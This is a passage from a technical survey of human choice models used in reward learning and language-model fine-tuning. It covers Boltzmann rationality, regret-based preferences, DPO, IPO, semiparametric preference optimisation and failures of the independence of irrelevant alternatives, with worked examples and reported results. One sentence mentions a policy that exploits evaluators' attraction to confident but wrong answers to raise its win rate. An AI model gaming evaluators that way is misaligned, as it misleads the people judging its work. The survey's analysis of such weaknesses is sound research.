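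Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations and comparisons for five known reward functions. They deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by using a marker that kept sliding and moved six times a second. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people already chose almost perfectly. The clearest gain (p = 0.0001) came when the learner could select which kind of feedback to request, because it could request comparisons when the fitted β showed that demonstrations were unreliable. The sample is small, and calibration requires people to adopt someone else's goal, which is easy when the goal concerns coloured squares but much harder when it is a sense of what makes a good answer.

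### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann model draws new noise for every choice, so it cannot represent habits. Suppose someone uses a door that is worse than the alternative by one unit of reward. At β = 1, the model gives this choice a probability of 0.27 on any one trip and about two in a million on ten trips in a row. A learner that sees all ten will infer that the person prefers that door. But if the person formed a habit on the first trip and never thought about it again, the other nine trips add very little evidence about their preference.

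Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, addressed this by applying the model to whole policies, which link a person's choices over time. An observer starts with a probability distribution over the policies a person might have and updates it with each action. After seeing the person use the worse door once, it expects them to use it again. Laidlaw and Dragan report that this method needed far less data than models trained to imitate people, and was as good at predicting people's behaviour and supporting collaboration with them. These results concern predicting what people do, so an observer who wants to know what people value would still have to decide which habits are mistakes.

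### What people compare

With comparisons, a learner also has to know which quantity people are judging. When Christiano and colleagues trained agents from short clips, they took the utility of a clip to be the sum of its rewards. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people instead judge how good the decisions in a clip are, and that they prefer the clip with less regret. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

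regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end)),

where V* is the value of a state to someone who acts optimally from then on. The probability of preferring clip 1 is then σ(β(regret₂ − regret₁)).

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until a person reaches an exit, and two clips start four steps away from it. The person walks two steps towards the exit in the first clip and two steps away from it in the second. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second ends six steps from the exit, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. At β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

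Knox and colleagues tested both models on human preferences, and the regret model described the preferences better and produced better learned rewards. The 2017 Enduro result also supports the regret model, since people gave the agent credit for closing in on the car ahead before its score had changed.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge regret but the learner assumes they judge summed reward. The learner then finds the optimal advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available, instead of the reward. The resulting policy can still be optimal, because the advantage is zero for the best action and negative for every other action, so a policy that maximises its sum picks the best action each time. But the advantage depends on the surroundings. If someone opens a second exit nearby,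 the learned scores still favour walking to the old one, whereas an agent maximising the true reward of −1 per step would walk to the new one.

For a language model that gives a single answer to a prompt, the two theories make the same predictions. The regret of an answer is the best possible score minus the answer's score, and the best possible score cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt. The predictions differ when people judge part of a longer conversation or the first few steps of an agent's work.

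The other options can also influence a choice. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, imagine that 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. In their example, adding the same London trip without coffee raises the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. Psychologists have observed such reversals in many tasks. No random utility model can produce them if the noise does not depend on the options offered, because anyone who ranks London with coffee first among the three trips must also rank it above Paris when there are only two.

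De Peuter and colleagues built a model in which people see utilities only roughly and also rely on noisy comparisons of single features. They tested it on four sets of human choices, scoring it by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. For choices among hotels, it scored 536, compared with 573 for the Boltzmann model. For a much larger set of choices among rental properties, the best version of their model scored 99,147, compared with 103,669 for the Boltzmann model. On a survey about alternative-fuel cars, both models scored worse than a simpler extension of the Boltzmann model that adjusts the weight on each feature to the options on offer. The experimenters had designed the hotel and property choices to provoke departures from the Boltzmann model, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary data.

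### Whether the model is good enough for the policy

Developers can reply that they need a reward that leads training to a good policy, not people's true utilities. A model can be wrong about how people choose and still provide such a reward.

Several of these results support the reply. When Ghosal and colleagues' learner assumed too low a β, it inferred less accurate rewards, but the resulting policies were about as good. Shah and colleagues' exact planner did not model bias. Policies based on the rewards it inferred from overconfident, underconfident and easily tempted demonstrators still earned between 96% and 99% of the maximum reward, as long as the demonstrators were not also noisy. Mistaking advantage for reward can also leave the best policy unchanged.

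In all these cases, the policy needed only limited information about the reward. In Shah and colleagues' grids, an agent could do nearly as well as possible by finding the best square and staying there, and most biased demonstrators eventually reached that square. But a person who discounts too steeply makes the wrong choice most often, and a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor copies the error. Chan and colleagues' observers could do worse than if they had learned nothing. The reply is therefore strongest when people usually choose well and the policy will face situations like the ones they judged. It is weakest for the ambitious uses of reward learning, where a system is supposed to act better than its teachers or in places they have never seen.

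Developers often check whether a policy is good enough by asking people which answers they prefer. If the annotators who supplied the training data are drawn to confident but wrong answers, the evaluators probably are too, and a policy that exploits this weakness will get a higher win rate. Detecting the problem requires questions with known answers or another standard that does not depend on the same judgments.

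### Letting β vary

Several researchers have tried to discount unreliable choices by letting β vary within a dataset. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaced the constant β with a function of the state, so the model can treat a driver as reliable on an open road and erratic at a complicated junction. Two proposals from 2026 apply the idea to comparisons, with β varying by item in one and by worker in the other.

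Horter and colleagues wanted to stop language models from learning errors such as the one people make in the Linda problem. Subjects read about a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda, and most judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. For each comparison, a language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality parameter for that comparison is then

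β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ sets the level of suspicion at which a comparison starts to lose influence and k sets how sharply it does so. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for instance, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and a choice with D = 0.8 gets 0.05.

This can reduce a biased label's influence almost to nothing, though it cannot correct the label. If three annotators give the biased answer and one gives the right answer, the reward model will assign a higher reward to the right answer only if the β of the right label is more than three times that of each biased label. In the example it is about twenty times as large.

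The researchers tested this on a dataset of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They generated the labels themselves, varying the proportions of right and biased answers. The table shows how often the model gave the right answer after training on these labels. Before this training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

| Right labels : biased labels | β fixed at 1, % right | β set by the judge, % right |
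|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 1 : 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 1 : 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

Fixed values of β below 1 did no better than β = 1, as expected from the scale ambiguity. Random values did not help either, so the improvement came from the judge's information about which labels to distrust.

How well the method works depends on that information. For 21 types of bias, the judge recognised the biased answer more than 85% of the time, and the share of right answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four types where the judge did little better than chance, the share rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ and to correct the judge where it consistently got things the wrong way round. All the labels were artificial, so the experiment does not show how often real annotators make these errors or whether the judge would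 catch them.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the judge supplies the normative assumption about which choices are mistakes. For the Linda problem, probability theory determines which answer is wrong. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say they prefer, and that risk is greater where there is no right answer.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each worker a separate β between −1 and 1 and estimates these values together with the rewards. A worker who clicks at random has a β of zero, so their labels have no effect on the reward estimates. A worker who deliberately gives wrong answers has a negative β, so their labels count as evidence for the item they rejected. At β = −1 and a utility gap of one, this worker picks the better item only 27% of the time, which is as informative as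 picking it 73% of the time.

They tested the method on two real datasets, each with a ground truth. In the first, about 4,100 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two people looked older. In the second, 624 workers made 11,763 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read. The figures are the percentage of pairs each method ordered correctly.

| Method | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
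| Bradley–Terry, one β for everyone | 79.01 | 68.04 |
| Crowd-BT, an older model of worker reliability | 79.17 | 70.02 |
| Boltzmann model with a β for each worker | 79.21 | 69.59 |

Estimating a separate β for each worker improves very little on a single β for faces, and by about 1.5 percentage points for passages. The gain for faces may be small partly because workers who failed easy test questions had already been removed from that dataset. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, the plain Bradley–Terry model's performance fell sharply, while methods that account for each worker's reliability declined much less. Estimating β for each worker therefore seems most useful as protection against badly contaminated data. It also needs enough labels from each worker. In simulations, the methods became less accurate as the same number of comparisons was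 spread over more people.

Allowing β to be negative brings back the mirror-image problem, because reversing the sign of every worker's β and every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. Fixing the sign requires something beyond the comparisons, such as the assumption that most workers are honest.

That assumption fails when most workers share a bias. A method that scores workers by how well they agree with the rest will rate someone who answers the Linda problem correctly as unreliable, or even adversarial. It would rate a careful worker with unusual values the same way.

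## From 2023: Fitting the language model to the choice likelihood directly

Standard RLHF uses the choice likelihood only to fit the reward model, and a separate reinforcement learning stage then trains the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can skip both steps and fit the language model to the comparisons directly. Its method, DPO, still assumes the Bradley–Terry model. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) lists Llama 3 and Zephyr among the language models fine-tuned with DPO.

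### Writing the reward in terms of the policy

DPO starts from the usual RLHF goal of maximising the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy π_0. For a single prompt x, the best policy follows in four steps.

1. The goal is to maximise Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y) − τ Σ_y π(y | x) ln(π(y | x) / π_0(y | x)).
2. Dividing by −τ turns this into minimising Σ_y π(y | x) [ln(π(y | x) / π_0(y | x)) − r(x, y)/τ].
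3. Let Z(x) = Σ_y π_0(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ), and let π*(y | x) = π_0(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x). The term in square brackets is then ln(π(y | x) / π*(y | x)) − ln Z(x), so the whole sum equals KL(π ‖ π*) − ln Z(x).
4. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*.

This formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), according to Zeng and colleagues, so there are more than 10^510 possible answers of 100 tokens.

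Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving for the reward instead. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = τ ln(π*(y | x) / π_0(y | x)) + τ ln Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same τ ln Z(x), and it cancels. Write h(y) for the log-ratio ln(π(y | x) / π_0(y | x)), which measures how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference does. The probability that an annotator prefers y_w to y_l is then σ(τ(h(y_w) − h(y_l))), and the loss is

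L = −ln σ(τ(h(y_w) − h(y_l))).

This is the reward-model loss with τh(y) as the score. The method works because comparisons leave the reward's constant for each prompt undetermined.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that writing the reward this way loses no generality, provided the reference policy gives every answer some probability. Subtracting τ ln Z(x) from any reward function puts it in the form τh(y) without changing the choice probabilities or the best policy. Every policy therefore corresponds to exactly one reward function, up to a constant for each prompt.

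### One update

The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −τ · (1 − σ(τ(h(y_w) − h(y_l)))) · (∇ ln π(y_w | x) − ∇ ln π(y_l | x)).

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one. As with a reward model, a label has more influence when the current policy implies that the label was improbable.

Suppose a prompt has three answers, and the reference policy gives A 50%, B 30% and C 20%. The policy is a softmax of three adjustable numbers, one for each answer, and starts equal to the reference. An annotator prefers B to A, and τ is 0.5. All the log-ratios are zero at first, so the label's probability is 0.5 and the gradient's weight is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With a step size of 2, B's number rises by 0.5 and A's falls by 0.5.

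| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.500 | 0.304 |
| Probability of B | 0.300 | 0.496 |
| Probability of C | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Implied reward gap, B minus A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 |

A second identical label would have a weight of 0.19, because the policy now partly fits it. The probability of C barely changes in this example because each answer has its own parameter. In a language model, all answers share parameters, so an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of answers that nobody compared.

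The factor that shrinks as the policy fits a label better matters in practice. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without it, simply raising the log-probability of preferred answers and lowering that of rejected ones, the model's output degenerated.

Rafailov and colleagues compared direct preference optimization (DPO) with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used in most earlier pipelines. In a test on film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On the Reddit posts from Stiennon and colleagues' project, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. In direct comparisons, people chose DPO's summary over PPO's 58% of the time.

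Both methods have the same optimum in theory, so these gains come from easier optimisation. The largest model had about six billion parameters. The dialogue test has no strong PPO baseline, because the publicly available PPO model that the researchers tried did no better than Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model without any fine-tuning.

### Two exponentials

DPO combines two exponentials that are easy to confuse. The first, exp(βu), is the Boltzmann model of how an annotator chooses. It follows from assuming Gumbel noise, and experiments can show that it is wrong. The second, exp(r/τ), appears in the formula for the best policy because the developer chose to maximize reward with a KL penalty. That formula follows by algebra and holds for any reward function, however people choose. If the reference policy gives all answers equal probability, the best policy is a softmax of r/τ, which is also the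 formula for the choices of a Boltzmann-rational person with utility r and β = 1/τ.

A developer can change the choice rule or the penalty separately. Replacing σ with Thurstone's normal curve in the DPO loss changes the assumption about how people choose but not the penalty. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) allows other penalties, which replace the logarithm in h(y) with another function without affecting the choice rule.

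If annotators have rationality β, the probability of a label is σ(βτ(h(y_w) − h(y_l))). Because β and τ are multiplied together, a more reliable annotator and a stronger KL penalty have the same effect on the loss.

*SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives every pair its own multiplier, τ. Language models rated the size and certainty of the quality difference in 59,960 pairs, and the method converts these ratings into values of τ between 0.03 and 0.3. The paper states that smaller values keep the policy closer to the reference, but the KL derivation implies the reverse. The best policy's log-ratio gap equals the reward gap divided by τ, so a smaller τ makes the log-ratio gap larger.

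Their description does fit the start of training. When the log-ratios are all zero, a pair with a multiplier of 0.3 has ten times the gradient of a pair with 0.03. But its gradient shrinks faster as the log-ratio gap grows, and at a gap of 20, the pair with 0.03 has about 14 times the gradient of the other. The researchers wanted to give clear differences more influence than doubtful ones, so reading the multipliers as rationality parameters fits their purpose better.

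They tested the method on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. With scores adjusted for answer length, the method beat DPO with a single tuned value on two of the four models they trained.

### When one answer always wins

Suppose everyone prefers answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of 1 only if the reward gap is infinite, and dividing that gap by τ leaves it infinite. The best policy therefore never gives answer B, even if τ is huge and the reference policy gives B half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) raised this objection to both RLHF and DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They traced the problem to the log-odds, which magnify small differences in probability near certainty. Raising the share of people who prefer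 A from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the reward gap as raising it from 50% to 91%.

Annotators in a small sample often all choose the same option, even though few preferences are unanimous in the wider population. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. When only one annotator judges a pair, as is common, the sample is always unanimous.

RLHF has the same problem in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy whenever the Bradley–Terry loss has a finite minimum, even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. They argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model, so it never fits the infinite gap, and the KL penalty can still limit the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise. Developers can stop its training early, but then the result depends on when they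 stop as well as on τ.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with the probability that a person prefers an answer to a random one from the policy that generated the data. This reward r lies between 0 and 1, so exp(r/τ) can favour one answer over another by a factor of at most exp(1/τ). IPO keeps the exponential that comes from the KL penalty but drops the one in the model of human choice. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that IPO can also handle preferences that form a cycle.

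Both methods have simple solutions when there are two answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. If a share p of people prefer A, the best policy gives A with probability σ(ln(p/(1 − p))/τ) under DPO and σ((p − 0.5)/τ) under IPO.

| Share preferring A | DPO, τ = 1 | DPO, τ = 5 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.569 | 0.574 | 0.515 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.715 | 0.620 | 0.524 |
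| 0.9999 | 1.000 | 0.863 | 0.622 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.525 |

In the last row, τ has no effect under DPO, while IPO stays close to the reference when τ is large. Values of τ are not directly comparable between the two methods because their rewards have different scales. At τ = 0.1, IPO would produce A 99.3% of the time when everyone prefers it.

For real comparisons, the IPO loss for each label is

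L = (h(y_w) − h(y_l) − 1/(2τ))².

Training moves the log-ratio gap toward 1/(2τ) and reduces it if it goes higher, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. If 80% of labels favour A and 20% favour B, the two groups of labels push the gap in opposite directions, and the average loss is lowest at a gap of 0.3/τ. The table's first row is based on this value.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both losses on a problem with three answers and one label for each pair. The labels ranked A over B, B over C and A over C. DPO ended up always giving A for every τ they tried, while IPO did so only when τ was small.

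According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), IPO adds a fixed margin to the reference policy's log-odds, which may be too small to reverse a bad ranking. If the reference makes the rejected answer 20 times as likely as the preferred one and τ is 0.5, a policy that fits the label perfectly still makes the rejected answer about 7 times as likely. A developer who chose a strong penalty arguably wanted this result.

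DPO has another weakness. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Both answers could become a hundred times less likely without changing the loss, and the lost probability would go to answers that no annotator had compared.

The experiments in the IPO paper used only these small problems. On a language model with eight billion parameters, Tang and Feng found that DPO did better than IPO on all four of their measures. Unlimited reward gaps are a flaw in the objective, but they may do little harm in a short training run.

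### Whether the curve has to be logistic

IPO drops the assumption that a utility gap determines the probability of a choice. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) propose a milder change in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, keeping the utilities and questioning only the logistic link function. They argue that a reward model often needs only order consistency, which means it scores one answer above another whenever the true reward does. A developer who generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score will pick the same answer after any order-preserving transformation of the scores. Annotators' accuracy can then vary with the utility gap in any way, as long as they are right more often than wrong and make fewer mistakes when the gap is larger.

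Sun and colleagues proved that a model that predicts the labels well enough will also order most answers correctly. But their bound applies only to a model that matches more than 85% of the labels, and InstructGPT's reward models matched about 72%.

They also proposed a simpler way to train a reward model. Their method splits each comparison into two examples, labels the preferred answer a win and the other a loss, and trains any standard classifier to tell wins from losses. An answer's score is the predicted log-odds that it wins. The classifier does not use information about which answers were compared with each other.

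They compared this with the Bradley–Terry loss in over 12,000 training runs. An existing reward model provided the labels in place of annotators, with noise that made between 5% and 38% of them wrong. They evaluated each learned model by having it pick the best of 500 answers and looking up that answer's true reward. Classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the noise increased, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

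The classifiers apparently did better because they were easier to fit to noisy data. They did not gain by avoiding a false assumption, since the simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The experiment does not show how well either method works when people's choices follow a different curve.

Order consistency is not enough for training with a KL penalty, because the best policy depends, through exp(r/τ), on the size of the gaps between rewards. Suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and τ is 1. The best policy gives the top answer 66.5% of the time. Changing that answer's reward from 2 to 10 preserves the order but raises this share to 99.98%.

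Sun and colleagues also had their simulated annotators compare answers to different prompts, which improved the reward models. Answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so their labels are noisy, while answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. The benefit was largest when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality. Such comparisons would also determine the unknown constant for each prompt. A reward model can easily score a recipe and an explanation of tax law on one scale, but it is less clear what a person would mean by preferring one to the other.

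### Learning the curve from the data

Kallus keeps the KL penalty, for which gaps matter, and estimates the link function along with the policy. If people prefer y_1 to y_0 with probability Φ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_0)) for some unknown increasing curve Φ, substituting DPO's expression for the reward gives

P(y_1 over y_0) = Ψ(h(y_1) − h(y_0)), where Ψ(t) = Φ(τt).

Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and both answers affect the choice only through one number, here the log-ratio gap. DPO is the special case in which Ψ(t) = σ(τt).

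When the curve Ψ is unknown, the data cannot determine the scale of the log-ratios, because stretching them all by the same factor and compressing Ψ to match leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged. Kallus therefore has the developer set a limit on the average KL divergence instead of a weight τ, then rescale the log-ratios after training until the policy meets the limit. A rich enough set of comparisons rules out uneven stretching, which would be a more serious problem. The gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, and only uniform stretching preserves such sums. The method needs only the distribution of the difference in noise between two options. It is therefore compatible with Yellott's theorem, which shows that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the noise on each option.

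Kallus proposes three estimators.

- **Profiling (PSPO).** For each candidate policy, find the increasing curve that best fits the labels, then choose the policy whose best curve gives the highest likelihood. This converges to the right policy, but Kallus proves nothing about how fast, and the likelihood is a rough surface to search.
- **Orthogonalising (OSPO).** For each candidate policy, estimate the curve by averaging the labels of comparisons with similar log-ratio gaps, then put that estimate into the likelihood. Errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the policy, so a curve that is off by 0.1 contributes an error on the order of 0.01. The method can return the policy upside down, favouring the worst answers, so the developer has to check its sign against the labels.
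- **Ranking (RSPO).** Skip the curve. Take one comparison in which the annotator chose the first answer and one in which the annotator chose the second. The log-ratio gap in favour of the first answer should be larger in the comparison where the annotator chose it. RSPO picks the policy that gets this right for as many such pairs of comparisons as possible.

Ranking avoids estimating a curve but may need more data. In one setting that Kallus analyses, the error bound shrinks as n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons for OSPO and about 4,000 times as many for RSPO. The exact ranking objective is a step function, which gradient methods cannot optimise, so Kallus replaces the steps with a logistic loss on pairs of comparisons. The guarantee does not cover that version.

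To test the methods, Kallus simulated annotators whose curve is the average of two logistic curves, one shifted left by s and the other shifted right by s. At s = 0 this is an ordinary logistic curve, and an answer one unit better wins 98% of the time. At s = 1.5 the curve is nearly flat in the middle, as if people barely noticed small differences. An answer one unit better then wins only 56% of the time, but an answer two units better wins 94%.

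The first experiment used small neural networks and 1,000 comparisons, and was repeated 1,000 times. All the methods did well at s = 0. As s grew, DPO's average reward fell. The ranking method still did well for small shifts, but its reward fell for larger ones because of its logistic loss. Profiling had a lower reward overall but was hardly affected by the shift, and OSPO had the highest reward throughout.

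Kallus then trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 5,000 prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback. Another reward model supplied the true reward, and the simulated annotators' choices followed the same family of curves. DPO again performed worse as the curve became less logistic, while the alternatives were less affected. OSPO and profiling gave noisier results than before, and the ranking method was the most stable. Kallus ran each method only four times and advises reading the results qualitatively.

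These experiments show how much harm a wrong curve can do, but they don't measure how well the logistic curve fits real annotators. The normal curve is so close to the logistic that switching between them would change little. All three methods also assume the same curve for every prompt. If medical answers are harder to judge than jokes, no single curve fits both. Kallus discusses a weaker assumption that lets the curve vary, but then one can learn little more from the labels than which answer is better, and generally not by how much.

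### Choosing from more than two answers

The cancellation that removes Z(x) works for choices from larger sets as well. If an annotator picks the best answer y_w from a set S, Tang and Feng's loss is

L = −ln [exp(τh(y_w)) / Σ_{y in S} exp(τh(y))],

which is McFadden's multinomial logit with τh(y) as the utility. If the annotator names the best k answers in order, the loss uses the Plackett–Luce likelihood instead, stopped after k places.

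Tang and Feng also tried a rank model, in which an answer's probability depends on its rank but not on the size of the utility gaps. The probability is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of better answers in the set and φ is between 0 and 1. At φ = 0.5, the best of three answers has a probability of 57%, the middle one 29% and the worst 14%. The model violates IIA, because removing the middle answer lowers the odds of the best over the worst from 4:1 to 2:1.

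Tang and Feng smoothed the rank model's steps with a logistic curve so that the model could be trained. The resulting gradient is largest when two answers have similar implied rewards and nearly vanishes when the rewards are far apart. For a label that contradicts an implied reward gap of 5, DPO's weight is 0.993, while the corresponding factor in the rank model is 0.007. Such labels are the most likely to be careless mistakes, and they have almost no effect on the rank model's training.

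They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method, using a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt. The table gives the percentage of each fine-tuned model's answers that a language-model judge preferred to a fixed set of reference answers. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of technical problems.

| Loss | Feedback on each prompt | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
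|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 24.4 | 24.8 | 23.6 | 42.5 |
| IPO | One pair | 33.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 | 58.4 |
| DPO | One pair | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| DPO | Top two, split into pairs | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| Multinomial logit | Best of five | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Multinomial logit | Top two of five | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
| Rank model | One pair | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 66.3 |
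| Rank model | Top two of five | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 |

Moving from DPO on pairs to the multinomial logit on five answers raised the AlpacaEval score by eight points, but the gain disappeared after adjusting for length, so much of it may come from longer answers. The gains on the other two benchmarks were two or three points. Identifying the second-best answer as well as the best improved results with the rank model but not with the multinomial logit. Ranking the top three or four of the five answers brought no clear further gain with the rank model.

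Splitting the rankings into pairs did much worse than using them whole. Splitting loses only a small part of a ranking's information when the Plackett–Luce model is correct and scores are linear in known features, but neither condition is likely to hold here. The best settings for one loss may also be poor for another.

The rank model's advantage over DPO was less consistent on other language models. With the top two of five answers, it scored lower than DPO on Gemma-2-9B after the adjustment for length (55.6% against 58.0%) and higher on Mistral-7B (29.6% against 23.3%). A reward model supplied all the rankings, so these results show which loss trains a better policy from such rankings, but not which rule people follow when choosing among five answers.

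## From 2023: Similar answers and wrongly assumed options

A planner who lists red and blue buses as separate options can correct the mistake by hand, because commuters have only a few ways to get to work. Text has far more near-duplicates. If ten words in an answer each have one suitable synonym, the answer has 1,024 versions that mean almost the same thing. The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which fails for a pony and two bicycles, should therefore fail much more often for language.

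*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the pony and bicycles with three messages that each guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of all people prefer dogs, adding "feline" to the other two messages lowers the Boltzmann model's predicted share for "dog" from a half to a third, although everyone who prefers dogs would still choose "dog".

### How the less popular answer wins

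The error causes more harm when developers infer scores from choices. Suppose 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, and nobody cares which version of their preferred kind they get. Annotators choose between two short answers and one detailed answer. Those who want a short answer divide evenly, so each short answer gets 30% of the choices and the detailed one gets 40%. A reward model fits these shares perfectly by scoring the detailed answer ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 higher than each short one. Policy training then favours detailed answers, even though most people prefer short ones. If annotators had seen one answer of each kind, the short one would have scored higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

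Xu and colleagues derived a general condition for this failure. Suppose the reference policy writes all the options and produces the popular kind with probability q. Among sets of K options that contain both kinds, the popular kind makes up an average share of

(q − q^K) / (1 − q^K − (1 − q)^K)

of the answers. Training favours the popular kind only if the share of people who prefer it is larger than this. For q = 0.8, the threshold is 50% with pairs, 60% with three options, 66% with four and 76% with eight. A 60% majority is therefore enough with pairs but not with larger sets. The threshold also rises with q, so a reference policy that already suits the majority makes the problem worse.

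In simulations with these values of q and the majority, standard RLHF and DPO learned to produce the popular kind when trained on pairs and the unpopular kind when trained on larger sets. Xu and colleagues add that the wider family of methods that includes IPO has the same weakness with more than two options.

In their set-up, the KL penalty becomes negligible as the dataset grows, so even a small error in the scores eventually determines the policy. A fixed penalty limits the error's effect. If the reference policy gives short answers 80% of the time and the scores wrongly favour detailed ones by 0.29, the best policy still gives short answers 75% of the time at τ = 1, but only 18% at τ = 0.1.

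The form of the feedback affects what training infers, as does the number of options. The table shows what training would infer from the same population judging two short answers and one detailed answer, assuming people order equally good answers at random.

| Feedback | Loss | Inferred odds, short : detailed |
|---|---|---|
| One answer of each kind | Bradley–Terry | 3 : 2 |
| Best of three | Multinomial logit | 3 : 4 |
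| Best of three, split into pairs | Bradley–Terry | 3 : 4 |
| Full ranking, split into pairs | Bradley–Terry | 3 : 2 |
| Full ranking | Plackett–Luce | 2 : 1 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting choices from larger sets into pairs might be more robust. In this example, that doesn't help if annotators name only their favourite, because picking the detailed answer counts as two wins for it over short answers, while picking a short answer counts as only one win over the detailed answer. Splitting full rankings into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, avoids this error because people who like short answers rank both of them above the detailed one.

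Xu and colleagues also trained a reward model, based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on answers to a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote mostly concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and was instructed to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. One training set had 800 pairs, each with one answer from each model. The other had 800 groups of four, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

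The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, both in pairs and in sets of four. The reward model trained on pairs correctly predicted about 70% of choices in new pairs. The one trained on sets of four did worse than guessing because it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. In those sets, three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, so each got about 23%, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%.

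The experiment used no human annotators, and the researchers chose the three-to-one mix themselves. But a developer could easily create such a mix by accident, for example by sampling most candidate answers from the better model.

### Where pairwise training assumes IIA

If annotators see only pairs, no two answers appear together in more than one set. Their odds therefore cannot change from one set to another, so the data cannot violate IIA. For a single pair, the Bradley–Terry model can fit any choice probability strictly between 0 and 1, because each corresponds to some utility gap. Three equal scores perfectly fit even the pet example, because each of its three pairs splits evenly.

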